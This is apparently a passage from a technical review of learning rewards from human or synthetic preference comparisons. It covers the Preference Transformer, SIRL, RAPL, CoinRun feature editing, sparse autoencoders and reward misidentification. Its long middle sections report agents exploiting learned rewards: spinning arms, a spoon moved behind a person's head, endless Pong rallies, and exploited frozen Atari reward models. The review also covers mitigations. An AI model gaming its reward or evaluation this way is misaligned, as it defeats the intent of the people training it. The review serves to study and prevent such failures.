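That may be right, but the weights are weak evidence for it. A step contributes $w_t \hat r_t$ to the score, so a step with a weight of 0.5 and a reward of 0 contributes nothing, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a reward of 20 contributes 2. Each step's activations also combine information from earlier steps, so a spike at the flip could partly reflect how the robot got into the corner. Finally, each weight applies to a whole step. The robot's heading, speed and position all change during a turn, and the weight doesn't show which of them mattered.

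The comparison with the LSTM doesn't settle how much the weights matter, because the two models differ in more than the weights. Researchers could test this more directly by making all the weights equal in the trained model and counting how many of its predicted choices change. They could also replace the flip with ordinary walking in an otherwise similar clip.

The agent receives only the rewards $\hat r_t$, not the weights. This could matter a good deal, because the comparisons constrain the rewards and weights only in combination. If a moment has a weight of 0.001, raising its reward by 100 while holding the weights fixed adds only 0.1 to the clip's score, so the comparisons hardly constrain that reward directly. The agent still receives the full increase of 100, before any rescaling. The weights also sum to 1, so adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every clip's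 score. The constant then cancels in any comparison, even between clips of different lengths. Under the ordinary formula, comparing clips of different lengths could reveal it.

### Teaching the features before the reward

The Preference Transformer learns its features and its reward from the same choices. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that such choices teach features poorly. Suppose a rater wants a robot to carry a mug both high above the table and far from a laptop, and values the two equally. To this rater, a trajectory that scores 2 on height and 0 on distance is as good as one that scores 0 on height and 2 on distance. A network can predict the rater's choices perfectly by computing only the sum of the two scores, but that sum is useless for someone who cares only about distance from the laptop.

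SIRL, short for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, therefore asks people a different question: which two of these three trajectories are most similar? A network $\phi$ turns each trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers, and training moves the embeddings of similar trajectories together. If $A$ and $P$ are the similar pair and $N$ is the odd one out, the loss is

$$\max\big(\lVert\phi(A)-\phi(P)\rVert^2 - \lVert\phi(A)-\phi(N)\rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0\big),$$

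plus the same expression with $A$ and $P$ swapped. It reaches zero once the odd one out is further away by a margin of at least $\alpha$. The researchers then fit a reward on top of the embedding, using ordinary comparisons.

In simulation, a program answered the questions using four known features, such as the distance to a laptop and the angle of the robot's hand. The networks received state variables, 19 numbers per trajectory in a small grid world and 2,037 for a robot arm. Bobu and colleagues then froze each embedding and fitted a linear regression, called a probe, to predict the four features from it. With enough questions, SIRL's embeddings predicted the features best. Embeddings trained on preferences did poorly, often worse than a random, untrained embedding. In the grid world, an embedding trained on the preferences of 50 simulated people carried less information about the features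 than the random one.

This result shows that features learned from comparisons can be a poor basis for a different reward. It doesn't show that the preference-trained networks had learned bad rewards for the raters who trained them, because a network can predict one person's choices without keeping the features separate. The untrained control was also useful, because without the random embedding, a moderately successful probe might have been mistaken for evidence that the networks had learned the features from the comparisons.

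The researchers repeated the test with ten people, most with a technical background, and two features: height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 questions about similarity. The resulting embedding predicted the features about twice as well as a random one. Rewards fitted on top of it also predicted new choices better, even for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out, though the improvement was smaller than in simulation. But the participants had heard a description of the two features beforehand, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this largely determined how participants saw the task. The study shows that a network can learn features from people who know what to look for, but people who have to decide for themselves what matters may give less consistent answers.

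### Aligning an image representation

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, applied a similar idea to images. Their method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), starts with a network already trained to classify photographs and adjusts only its last layer, which turns each image into an embedding of 32 numbers. A simulated rater ranks sets of three videos by the true reward, and training moves the best video's embedding closer to the second-best video's than to the worst's.

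RAPL computes the reward from frame embeddings rather than training a network to output it. It matches frames of the robot's video to frames of an expert's so that the total distance between their embeddings is as small as possible (a technique called optimal transport). Each frame's reward is the negative of its share of that distance, so the robot gets more reward for looking like the expert in the respects the embedding captures.

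In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. Agents trained with RAPL on 150 rankings succeeded about 70% of the time, while agents trained with an ordinary reward model on the same rankings succeeded at most about 10% of the time. The rank correlation with the true reward was 0.59 for RAPL and 0.38 for the ordinary model. When the researchers added objects in distracting colours, the correlation was 0.61 for RAPL and 0.26 for the ordinary model. The agents received the true state, so only the rewards depended on images.

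RAPL had an advantage in this comparison because its reward also used ten expert videos that the ordinary reward model didn't have. The videos alone can't explain the result, since several other image embeddings failed with the same videos and matching method. But Tian and colleagues did not combine the ordinary model's embedding with the expert videos, so the ordinary model may have learned poor features, or learned useful ones and combined them badly.

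Researchers drew heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to each model's embedding. RAPL's embedding drew mainly on the objects and the goal, while the ordinary model's drew on the robot arm and the background. With twice as many comparisons, the ordinary model's embedding drew slightly more on the objects. The researchers call this analysis a linear probe, but it doesn't test whether the embedding carries a concept such as "the objects are together". It supports the more limited conclusion that 150 comparisons can leave a reward model relying on parts of the picture that look irrelevant, and that more comparisons help.

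In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a real robot arm with 20 human rankings per task. The learned reward then ranked 200 more examples automatically, and the robot's policy learned from those. A user judged the robot's behaviour in 15 set-ups of each task. The table gives the share the user approved.

| Task | Before training | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 60 rankings |
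|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Put a fork gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hold a bag of crisps by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so RAPL's lead over the model with 60 rankings is uncertain for the cup and the fork. The ordinary model's main problem on those tasks seems to have been too few labels, but tripling the labels made no difference on the bag.

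### Finding and disabling features in a game-playing agent

The evidence from these studies comes from attention weights, linear regression and heat maps. Interventions could test whether a network uses its features. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) carried one out on an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to avoid enemies and buzzsaws and collect a coin at the end of each level. The agent's network takes a single colour image and outputs a policy and a value, which is roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level.

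The researchers calculated how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered the value. They grouped units that tended to be active together into a small number of features and named each feature after the pieces of game images that activated it most. Some features responded to coins and others to buzzsaws or enemies.

Identifying the network's features explained errors that a map of the input could only have located. At one point, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a yellow-brown shape in the background. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network detected a buzzsaw where the agent was crouching.

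The researchers then edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, buzzsaw failures rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. So the network did use the feature, and mostly as its name suggests. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The edited network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the analysis missed.

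A reward model is in some ways easier to study than an agent, because researchers can read the effect of an edit directly from the model's output without running thousands of levels. Movement is harder to study, because an Atari reward model has to detect it by comparing four frames. Hilton and colleagues drew their agent's speed into a corner of each image, partly to avoid visualising several frames at once.

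Reward models may also have fewer features that people can recognise. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels, two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable, compared with 84% after training on 100,000 levels, though these judgements were subjective. Hilton and colleagues suspect that varied training data forces a network to learn general features instead of memorising, but they call the idea highly unproven. If they are right, a reward model trained on a few thousand clips of Breakout may be hard to interpret with this method, because every game starts with the same wall of bricks.

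### Sparse autoencoders on language reward models

Researchers who study language models often use sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a common version, a second network turns the activations $h$ into feature strengths $f$, none of them negative, and reconstructs $h$ from them as $Df$. Training minimises

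$$\lVert h - Df\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies sparse autoencoders to a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to imitate human preferences between written answers, and looks for the features that raise or lower its reward most. The preference model was weak, and according to one comment on the post, it didn't separate preferred from rejected answers very well. Another comment suggests that the autoencoder found relevant features but split them inefficiently, with several similar features for web addresses. An autoencoder for Breakout might likewise produce a separate "ball near a brick" feature for each part of the screen.

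Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, use the method to find safety-related features in language reward models. The reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes its reward from such features, so changing the weights of its last layer changes its preferences. This design guarantees that the reward uses the features, but researchers still have to check that the features are labelled correctly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, look for features that predict preferences but are unreliable under changes that preserve the input's meaning, such as paraphrasing. An equivalent test for video could change the lighting or background while keeping the behaviour the same.

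An autoencoder needs no labels, so an agent could supply as many frames as training requires. The features would be harder to name than those found in text. When Hilton and colleagues tried to generate images that strongly activate a CoinRun feature, they got only shapeless clouds of colour beyond the first layer, so they had to rely on examples from the game.

Researchers can also apply sparse autoencoders to the comparisons instead of the reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does this for text, and distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. The distinction matters just as much for video, because if a robot's hand is at the same height in every clip, the raters' choices can't show whether they care about height.

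### A proposed experiment on Breakout

A proposed experiment would test whether a Breakout reward model represents an imminent hit and uses that representation. Researchers would train one reward model on 5,500 human comparisons and another on the same number of comparisons labelled by the game's score, and keep an untrained network as a control. All three would receive four greyscale frames as input, with the score blacked out. At 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, the human labelling would take about five to eight hours.

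The researchers could use Toybox, the editable versions of Atari games from the previous section, to build pairs of situations with the ball in the same place, but moving towards a brick in one and away from it in the other. A network that reacts only to a bright spot in the latest frame would respond identically to both. The researchers would train a probe on each hidden layer to tell the two situations apart, then test it on brick arrangements not used in its training. The earlier frames still show where the ball came from, so a probe may succeed even on the untrained network. Only a clear improvement over that control would suggest that training had made the feature easier to read.

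For the intervention, let $h$ be the activations when the ball is moving away, $h^*$ those when it is approaching, and $u$ the direction that the probe found, again with length 1. The researchers would change $h$ only along $u$ and measure how much of the difference in reward this accounts for:

$$h' = h + \big(u\cdot(h^*-h)\big)\,u, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\hat r(h')-\hat r(h)}{\hat r(h^*)-\hat r(h)}.$$

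If the reward is 0.1 for the ball moving away and 0.9 for the ball approaching, and the change raises it from 0.1 to 0.7, the share is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A share near 0 would mean that the reward hardly depends on this direction, even if the probe is accurate. Random directions would provide a baseline. The measure only makes sense for pairs whose rewards clearly differ.

The researchers would then repeat the procedure for a ball about to hit the paddle. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, human raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. If the model trained on human labels learned this priority, the paddle feature should affect its reward more than it affects the reward of the model trained on the game's score. Training several models of each kind would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between training runs.

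## Why can a reward model predict choices well and still reward the wrong behaviour?

Researchers usually test a reward model by counting how many comparisons held out from training it predicts correctly. The held-out clips come from the same agents as the training clips, so a good result shows only that the model ranks familiar behaviour well. An agent trained with the reward model soon behaves in new ways, which the model must also score. This can lead to reward misidentification, where the learned reward predicts held-out comparisons accurately but produces bad behaviour when an agent maximises it.

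Suppose a simplified robot feeds a person with a spoon. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, in metres, with negative values behind it, and let the true reward be $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. If the robot approaches from the front in every recorded trajectory, $d$ is never negative, so $-d$ equals $-|d|$ at every step. A reward model that learns $-d$ therefore predicts all the comparisons perfectly, including the held-out ones.

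An agent trained on $-d$ reaches positions where the two formulas give different rewards. It earns 0 per step with the spoon at the mouth but 0.3 per step with the spoon 30 centimetres behind it, where the true reward is −0.3. Training favours whatever earns more reward, so the agent learns to move the spoon past the person's head. No clip showed a spoon behind anyone's head, so the data contained no evidence against $-d$ there.

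Optimisation also makes overrating a behaviour matter more than underrating it. The agent avoids unfamiliar behaviours that the reward model underrates, often with little harm, but seeks out those it overrates. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours are all equally bad, and the model's errors on them are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on average, but it typically overrates the behaviour it scores highest by about 3.2, and an agent will settle on that behaviour if it finds it.

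### Accurate rewards, useless robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this failure systematically in simulated robots. In its three main tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program, not human raters, compared whole trajectories by their true reward. The reward model received state variables and actions, not images.

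To get trajectories of varying quality, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward and made it act at random in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its steps. Pairing 324 trajectories in every possible way gave 52,326 comparisons. They tested the reward models on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories, then trained new agents for a million steps on either the learned reward or the true one. The table shows averages over three runs.

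| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, learned / true reward | True reward earned, learned / true | Learned reward earned, learned / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.10 / 0.83 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 / 0.99 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 / 0.97 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward gave the failing agents higher totals than the successful ones, so the failures came from the reward rather than the learning algorithm.

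The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. If the six noise levels were equally common, about five in six pairs contained trajectories with different amounts of random action. A network could get many of those pairs right by detecting jerky movement, without learning much about reaching or feeding.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a trajectory with a folded arm below a successful reach, yet it scored folding and spinning above both. In the training data, joint speed was weakly correlated with reward, and the model had learned a small positive slope for it. A small slope is harmless while speeds stay in a narrow range, but the agent found speeds that no training trajectory contained. To use invented numbers, if each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward, a speed of 5 adds 0.05 per step, but a speed of 200 adds 2.

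The feeding robot's reward model made the same error as in the simplified example. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from in front, and the model learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth along one axis, rather than a smaller absolute difference. The team's saliency maps show a nearly constant slope for this variable, but the slope of a correct reward would change sign behind the head. The scratching model made a similar mistake and also put too much weight on two of the arm's joints, so its agent turned the last part of the arm in circles near the itch. The same model had correctly ranked another kind of flailing below real scratching.

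More comparisons helped in only some cases. As the dataset grew from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326 comparisons, the success rate at feeding rose from 0.06 to 0.44 and then to 0.60. The success rate at scratching never exceeded 0.013. The reaching agent's true reward fell from −13.3 with the smallest dataset to −42.7 with the largest, even though the reward model's test accuracy improved. The agent also performed poorly at every dataset size in Lunar Lander, a fourth task in which it lands a small spacecraft.

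HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, is the counterexample. With 780 comparisons, its reward was misidentified too. With 52,326, the learned reward gave a higher score to an agent trained on the true reward than to one trained on the learned reward, so Tien and colleagues attribute the remaining gap in performance to the reinforcement learning. They think the learned reward was better here because the task is simple. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

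### What makes misidentification more likely

The reaching task's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. The network also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates, none of which affect that reward. Removing these distractor features greatly improved the agent's performance, and the more of them were left in, the worse it did. Test accuracy also rose slightly when they were removed, so the data contained some evidence that they were irrelevant, but too little for the network to learn to ignore them.

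Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, where the main error involved a relevant one. The reward should depend on the difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions, but the network had used that difference in the wrong way, so the robot would still reach behind the person's head.

Making the reward model larger did not reliably fix the problem either. Results improved steadily with model size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset, and larger models tended to do worse when datasets were small.

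To test the effect of wrong answers, Tien and colleagues used four of the imperfect synthetic raters from *B-Pref*. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high with all four, while the agents' performance fell sharply. For two of the raters, the models were at least as accurate as those trained on the perfect rater's answers. In one case, models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy, so selecting by validation accuracy would have favoured the models that led to worse behaviour.

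A few wrong labels were enough to harm the agent. In one experiment with the rater that draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, under 3% of the labels were wrong, and adding more comparisons with the same error rate appeared to make the agent worse. Noise and distractor features together did more damage than either alone. Labeling mistakes had less effect on most of the Atari agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues, perhaps because the team kept collecting comparisons during training, though the tasks and inputs were also different.

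The worst results came from hiding something the rater cares about. In the feeding task, preferences depend partly on whether food reaches the mouth or falls on the floor. When the reward model could see the food variables, the agent succeeded 97% of the time. When it couldn't, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon neatly to the mouth while spilling what was on it. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, which also gave the model all the relevant variables. A larger network may explain the difference.)

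An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so it didn't need that information to behave well. But the reward model needed it to learn what good behaviour was. With the food hidden, the reward model could only fit the rater's dislike of spills using the remaining variables, and it put weight on a joint angle and two components of the action. Here the reward model lacked information about the scene, whereas in the grasping illusion the raters lacked it. The 2017 robot experiments ran the same risk, since raters and reward model had different inputs.

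Scratching failed even though the network received all the information it needed to recognise a scratch, in the form of positions and forces for the current and previous steps. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough from its previous point of contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network didn't learn this rule, even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and perfect labels. Performance rose dramatically once the researchers added a variable that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

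One suspected cause is that networks learn simple correlations between a few variables and the reward when those correlations hold throughout a trajectory. A rule that combines several variables, each relevant only in certain circumstances, is harder to learn. If a simple correlation already predicts over 90% of the choices, the remaining errors may provide too little training signal for the network to learn the complicated rule.

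### Close to the true reward in the wrong places

Tien and colleagues computed the EPIC distance between learned and true rewards on two sets of steps: those in the reward model's training data and those that agents took later. In two of their comparisons, the order reversed between the two sets.

| Learned reward | Distance from true reward, training data | Distance from true reward, agents' behaviour |
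|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

On the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels, but on the agents' own behaviour it was further away. These differences are small and come from three runs. The comparison of network sizes is more striking. The larger network fitted the training data slightly better, but on the agents' own behaviour its distance from the true reward was 0.707, the same as for an unrelated reward.

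Before training an agent, researchers can measure a learned reward only on the steps they already have, and on those steps the bad rewards looked slightly better. Hidden information was easier to detect, because the distance on the training data was already 0.684 without the food variables, compared with 0.165 with them.

The researchers also measured how far agents strayed from the training data. They trained a classifier to tell the agents' steps from those in the training data and used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Hiding the food raised it from 4.7 to 45.7, and leaving out the "scratched" variable raised it from 8.6 to 15.6. The pattern has exceptions, as removing distractors from the feeding task increased the divergence and noisy labels slightly reduced it in one of the reaching experiments. Agents seem to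 stray from the data often when a reward is wrong, but how far they stray is not a reliable measure of how wrong the reward is.

### Endless rallies and frozen rewards

Rewards learned from pixels fail in similar ways. When Christiano and colleagues collected all 5,500 synthetic labels for Pong at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

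A likely reason is that an untrained Pong player often misses the ball and seldom scores. Most informative comparisons would then be between a clip in which the agent lost a point and one in which it didn't. A reward that only penalises lost points would correctly predict nearly all of these comparisons. But an agent trained on it would have no reason to win a rally, and would even have a reason to avoid winning, because each new rally brings another risk of missing. The model would have learned a real part of the game's reward, so this failure can happen without a spurious feature if the clips show too little of the game.

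Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs, in which comparisons had continued throughout training, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The reward models took images as input and were probably trained on synthetic labels, since the team had several runs to choose from only when it used synthetic labels.

No new agent trained on the finished reward model did significantly better than the original agents, even though a fixed model should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. The new agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye did much worse. Their learned reward rose steeply during training while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly.

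The team's explanation is timing. A frozen reward model may match the game's reward well over 1,000 steps but only roughly over 25, because it gives the reward a little too early or too late. An agent can exploit these timing errors much as the agent in the lamp example exploited the button. Comparisons also give the model little information about how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points loses both to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, so the model can learn the difference between those two only from other pairs whose scores happen to fall in between.

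These experiments differ from the robot ones in nearly every detail, including the input, learning algorithm and clip length, so misidentification is probably not specific to networks that take state variables. Pixel inputs also contain their own shortcuts, such as the score display in Seaquest.

### Fresh comparisons during training

Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong failure that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Ibarz and colleagues supply the best evidence for this view, because they found persistent reward hacking only when they had frozen the reward. When an agent trained alongside its reward model started to exploit an error, clips of the exploit entered the pool, the rater marked them down, and the reward for that behaviour fell. In the feeding example, a single comparison between a clip of a spoon behind someone's head and a clip of a spoon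 at the mouth would contradict $-d$.

Correcting the reward model takes time, and the agent keeps exploiting the error until then. In these experiments, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels. Human raters labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent took around 1.2 million steps between sessions. A temporary drop does no harm in a simulated game, but a real feeding robot would have to carry out the exploit near someone's face before a rater could object to it.

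The exploit also has to appear in the clips people compare. Ibarz and colleagues picked clips at random and asked for fewer comparisons as training went on. Their schedule works out at roughly 53 pairs per 100,000 steps at the start and 5 at the end. If an exploit takes up 5% of the agent's time, the chance that at least one clip shows it is over 99% with 53 pairs, but only about 40% with 5. An exploit that earns high reward will probably become more common and get caught later, but a rare and dangerous one may be missed.

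Raters then have to recognise the fault and object to it. More comparisons would not have fixed the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp the object, because each new clip would have fooled people in the same way. A synthetic rater can also miss a fault. In Seaquest, the submarine never learned to resurface for air. The synthetic rater's penalty for the end of a game was small, and the agent could make up for it by using the extra time to shoot enemies. With the learned reward it scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward. If surfacing lowered the total that the synthetic rater was counting, no amount of its feedback would have taught the agent to surface.

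The frozen rewards came from runs in which feedback had continued to the end, yet new agents still found ways to exploit them. Feedback had kept the original agent away from errors in the reward model or corrected the ones it reached, but other errors remained. Anyone who reuses the reward to train a second agent therefore has to keep collecting human feedback during that training.

Tien and colleagues report an experiment in which adding new comparisons did not fix the agent's behaviour. They started with a reward model and an agent trained on the original data, recorded 10 new trajectories from the agent, and had the program compare these with one another and with all the old ones. They then briefly retrained both networks and repeated the cycle 50 times. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent still performed poorly.

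A shortage of new labels can't explain this. Even if the experiment started from the largest dataset, each cycle would have added 3,285 comparisons, for a total of about 164,000, three times the original number. All were correct, and many showed the agent's latest mistakes. One reason may be that the program compared whole trajectories. In the Atari games, a 1.7-second clip of an exploit shows fairly precisely where the model should lower the reward, whereas a whole trajectory shows only that something in a long sequence was bad. The short retraining phases may also not have moved the networks far enough from the bad solution they started with. The experiment, which the researchers call preliminary, doesn't separate these explanations, but it does make it hard to accept that fresh feedback is a general solution.

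Researchers can also look for faults deliberately instead of waiting for the agent to make them common. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a hand-written reward and uses preferences to learn a correction to add to it, with a targeted exploration strategy to look for the steps that need correcting. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed far fewer preferences than methods that learn a reward from scratch. This makes sense if the hand-written reward is mostly right, because correcting a few steps can then be enough. There may be no such starting point for tasks like the backflip, where people chose comparisons because a reward formula was hard to write.

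### When no new behaviour is available

When researchers have only a fixed set of recordings, they can try to stop an agent from exploiting the learned reward by penalising behaviour that differs from the training data. Tien and colleagues tested this with the classifier they had used to estimate the KL divergence. They subtracted its output, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, from the learned reward, using values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10. Performance got worse. The classifier was a network trained on a limited set of steps, and it stayed fixed while the agent trained, so the agent could exploit its errors too. The researchers think other penalties might still work. An obvious one to try is a classifier that keeps learning from the agent's new behaviour.

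Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, try to get more information from the recordings. They built Confusing Minigrid, a set of six small grid-world tasks, each with a feature that usually accompanies success. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Most recorded agents stop only at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward still water. In the other three, the misleading feature is the goal's usual position or colour, which changes in the test environment. The reward model received a list of numbers describing the grid, and the labels appear to have been synthetic.

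Their method, IMPEC, chooses which trajectories to ask about and arranges them in order from best to worst. To choose, it estimates how much it would learn about the reward model's weights $\theta$ from finding out a trajectory's position $\psi$ in the current order $T$:

$$I(\theta;\psi \mid T,\xi) = H(\theta \mid T,\xi) - H(\theta \mid \psi,T,\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is the trajectory and $H$ measures uncertainty. In practice, the program samples ten versions of the network and picks the trajectory whose position varies most between them. For example, if the agent stops in the middle of the room, a network that rewards still water would place that trajectory near the top, and one that rewards the goal would place it near the bottom, so a rater's answer would show which network is right.

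The program then finds the trajectory's place by comparing it with one in the middle of the order, then with one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Each position implies many other preferences, because a trajectory that beats the tenth-best also beats everything below it. This way, 119 correct answers are enough to order 30 trajectories, which gives 435 labelled pairs.

The table shows the agents' average true return over five runs. Both methods had the same limit of 300 questions in the easier tasks and 600 in the two hardest. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this large if IMPEC were no better than ordinary training.

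| Task | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Still water | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Still water | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | Goal's usual position | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | Key's usual colour | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | Door's usual wall | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

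The averages combine runs that worked with runs in which the model had learned the misleading feature. In a follow-up with 25 runs of each method, 6 ordinary runs and 2 IMPEC runs failed. This difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.08), so the evidence for IMPEC is suggestive. Ordinary training also became reliable when Chen and colleagues used 1,500 comparisons. They describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but IMPEC used 300 questions in total, so it reduces the rater's time by a factor closer to five.

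One wrong answer can misplace a trajectory in the ranking and produce a series of wrong labels. The researchers acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to noise, and they kept the noise in their experiments fairly low. The method also needs recordings that can expose a wrong reward. If no agent ever stopped away from the goal, every ranking would be compatible with a reward for still water.

### Asking for reasons

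If size and colour always go together in the clips, no choice between them can show which one the rater cares about, but the rater could simply say. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each comparison. Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$. A language model that stays fixed turns the description of the task into a list $\theta$ and the reason into a list $\psi$. The reward is $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

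$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau) = \phi(\tau)-\phi_{\parallel}(\tau).$$

Training fits the rater's choices using only the reward from $\phi_{\parallel}$. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in the reward from $\phi_{\perp}$ between the two trajectories, so that nothing unrelated to the reason can explain the choice.

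The researchers tested this in simulation with a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. The larger cube was always red in two tasks (pick and pull) and always blue in the other two (push and place). A program generated the labels and attached the same reason to each one, that the cube is larger. The table shows how often models with image input chose correctly after the researchers swapped the colours.

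| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Four tasks, with reasons (stricter version) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Before the swap, the models trained on one task had been right in 83% to 100% of cases. An accuracy of 5% afterwards is far below guessing, so the pull model had learned to prefer a colour. As the middle row shows, training on tasks with the colours reversed recovered much of the accuracy without any reasons. The reasons probably depend on that variety too, because the network learns what to encode along the direction for "larger". If red and large always coincided, it could encode redness there and still fit all the training data.

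Adding more comparisons of the same kind helped much less. In a version of the experiment with state variables, the methods that didn't use the reasons in this way improved only marginally as the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000. Reasons for just a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on picking after the swap from 54% to 78%, so raters might not have to explain every choice. But real people give vague, mistaken or incomplete reasons. Hwang and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, along with the lack of tests on real robots.

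### From synthetic raters to people

All the controlled experiments on robots and grids in this section used labels generated by programs, so it is uncertain how often human comparisons lead to the failures that Tien and colleagues found. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) attributes the common use of program-generated labels to the cost of human labels.

People might do better than a program in some respects. A person who sees a spoon drift slightly past the mouth may penalise it heavily, even though the true reward would hardly change, and so give the model a stronger hint that the direction matters. But people might also do worse, because their mistakes aren't random, unlike those of a program that flips one answer in ten. If a person tends to prefer smooth movement, or whichever clip is easier to follow, their errors correlate with a visible feature, and the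 model can learn that feature as if it were part of the task.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators name the qualities that matter to them, such as speed or carefulness, and compare trajectories on each one separately. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used success labels or a single overall preference. Separate judgements stop a model from confusing one named quality with another when the recordings contain both fast, careless attempts and slow, careful ones, but they can't help with a feature nobody names. If every careful attempt in the recordings happens to keep the arm on the left side of the table, the model can't learn from comparisons of carefulness that the side is irrelevant.

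## What changes when the reward model starts from a pretrained vision-language model?

Most of the reward models described so far learned a single task from a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons. They could predict people's choices as well from a colour or joint speed that happened to accompany good behaviour as from the behaviour itself. Several robotics groups now start instead from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large numbers of images and texts. They give it a robot video and a sentence such as "pull the drawer out", and tune it to judge how far the robot has got, whether it has succeeded, or which of two videos shows the task done better.

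When the reward model starts from a pretrained vision-language model, one network can serve many robots and tasks. Researchers hope that a network that can already recognise a drawer will reward an open drawer, rather than whatever else the training videos of open drawers had in common. But people now tell the model what they want mainly through the sentence describing the task, and much less by choosing between clips.

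### How Robometer computes a reward

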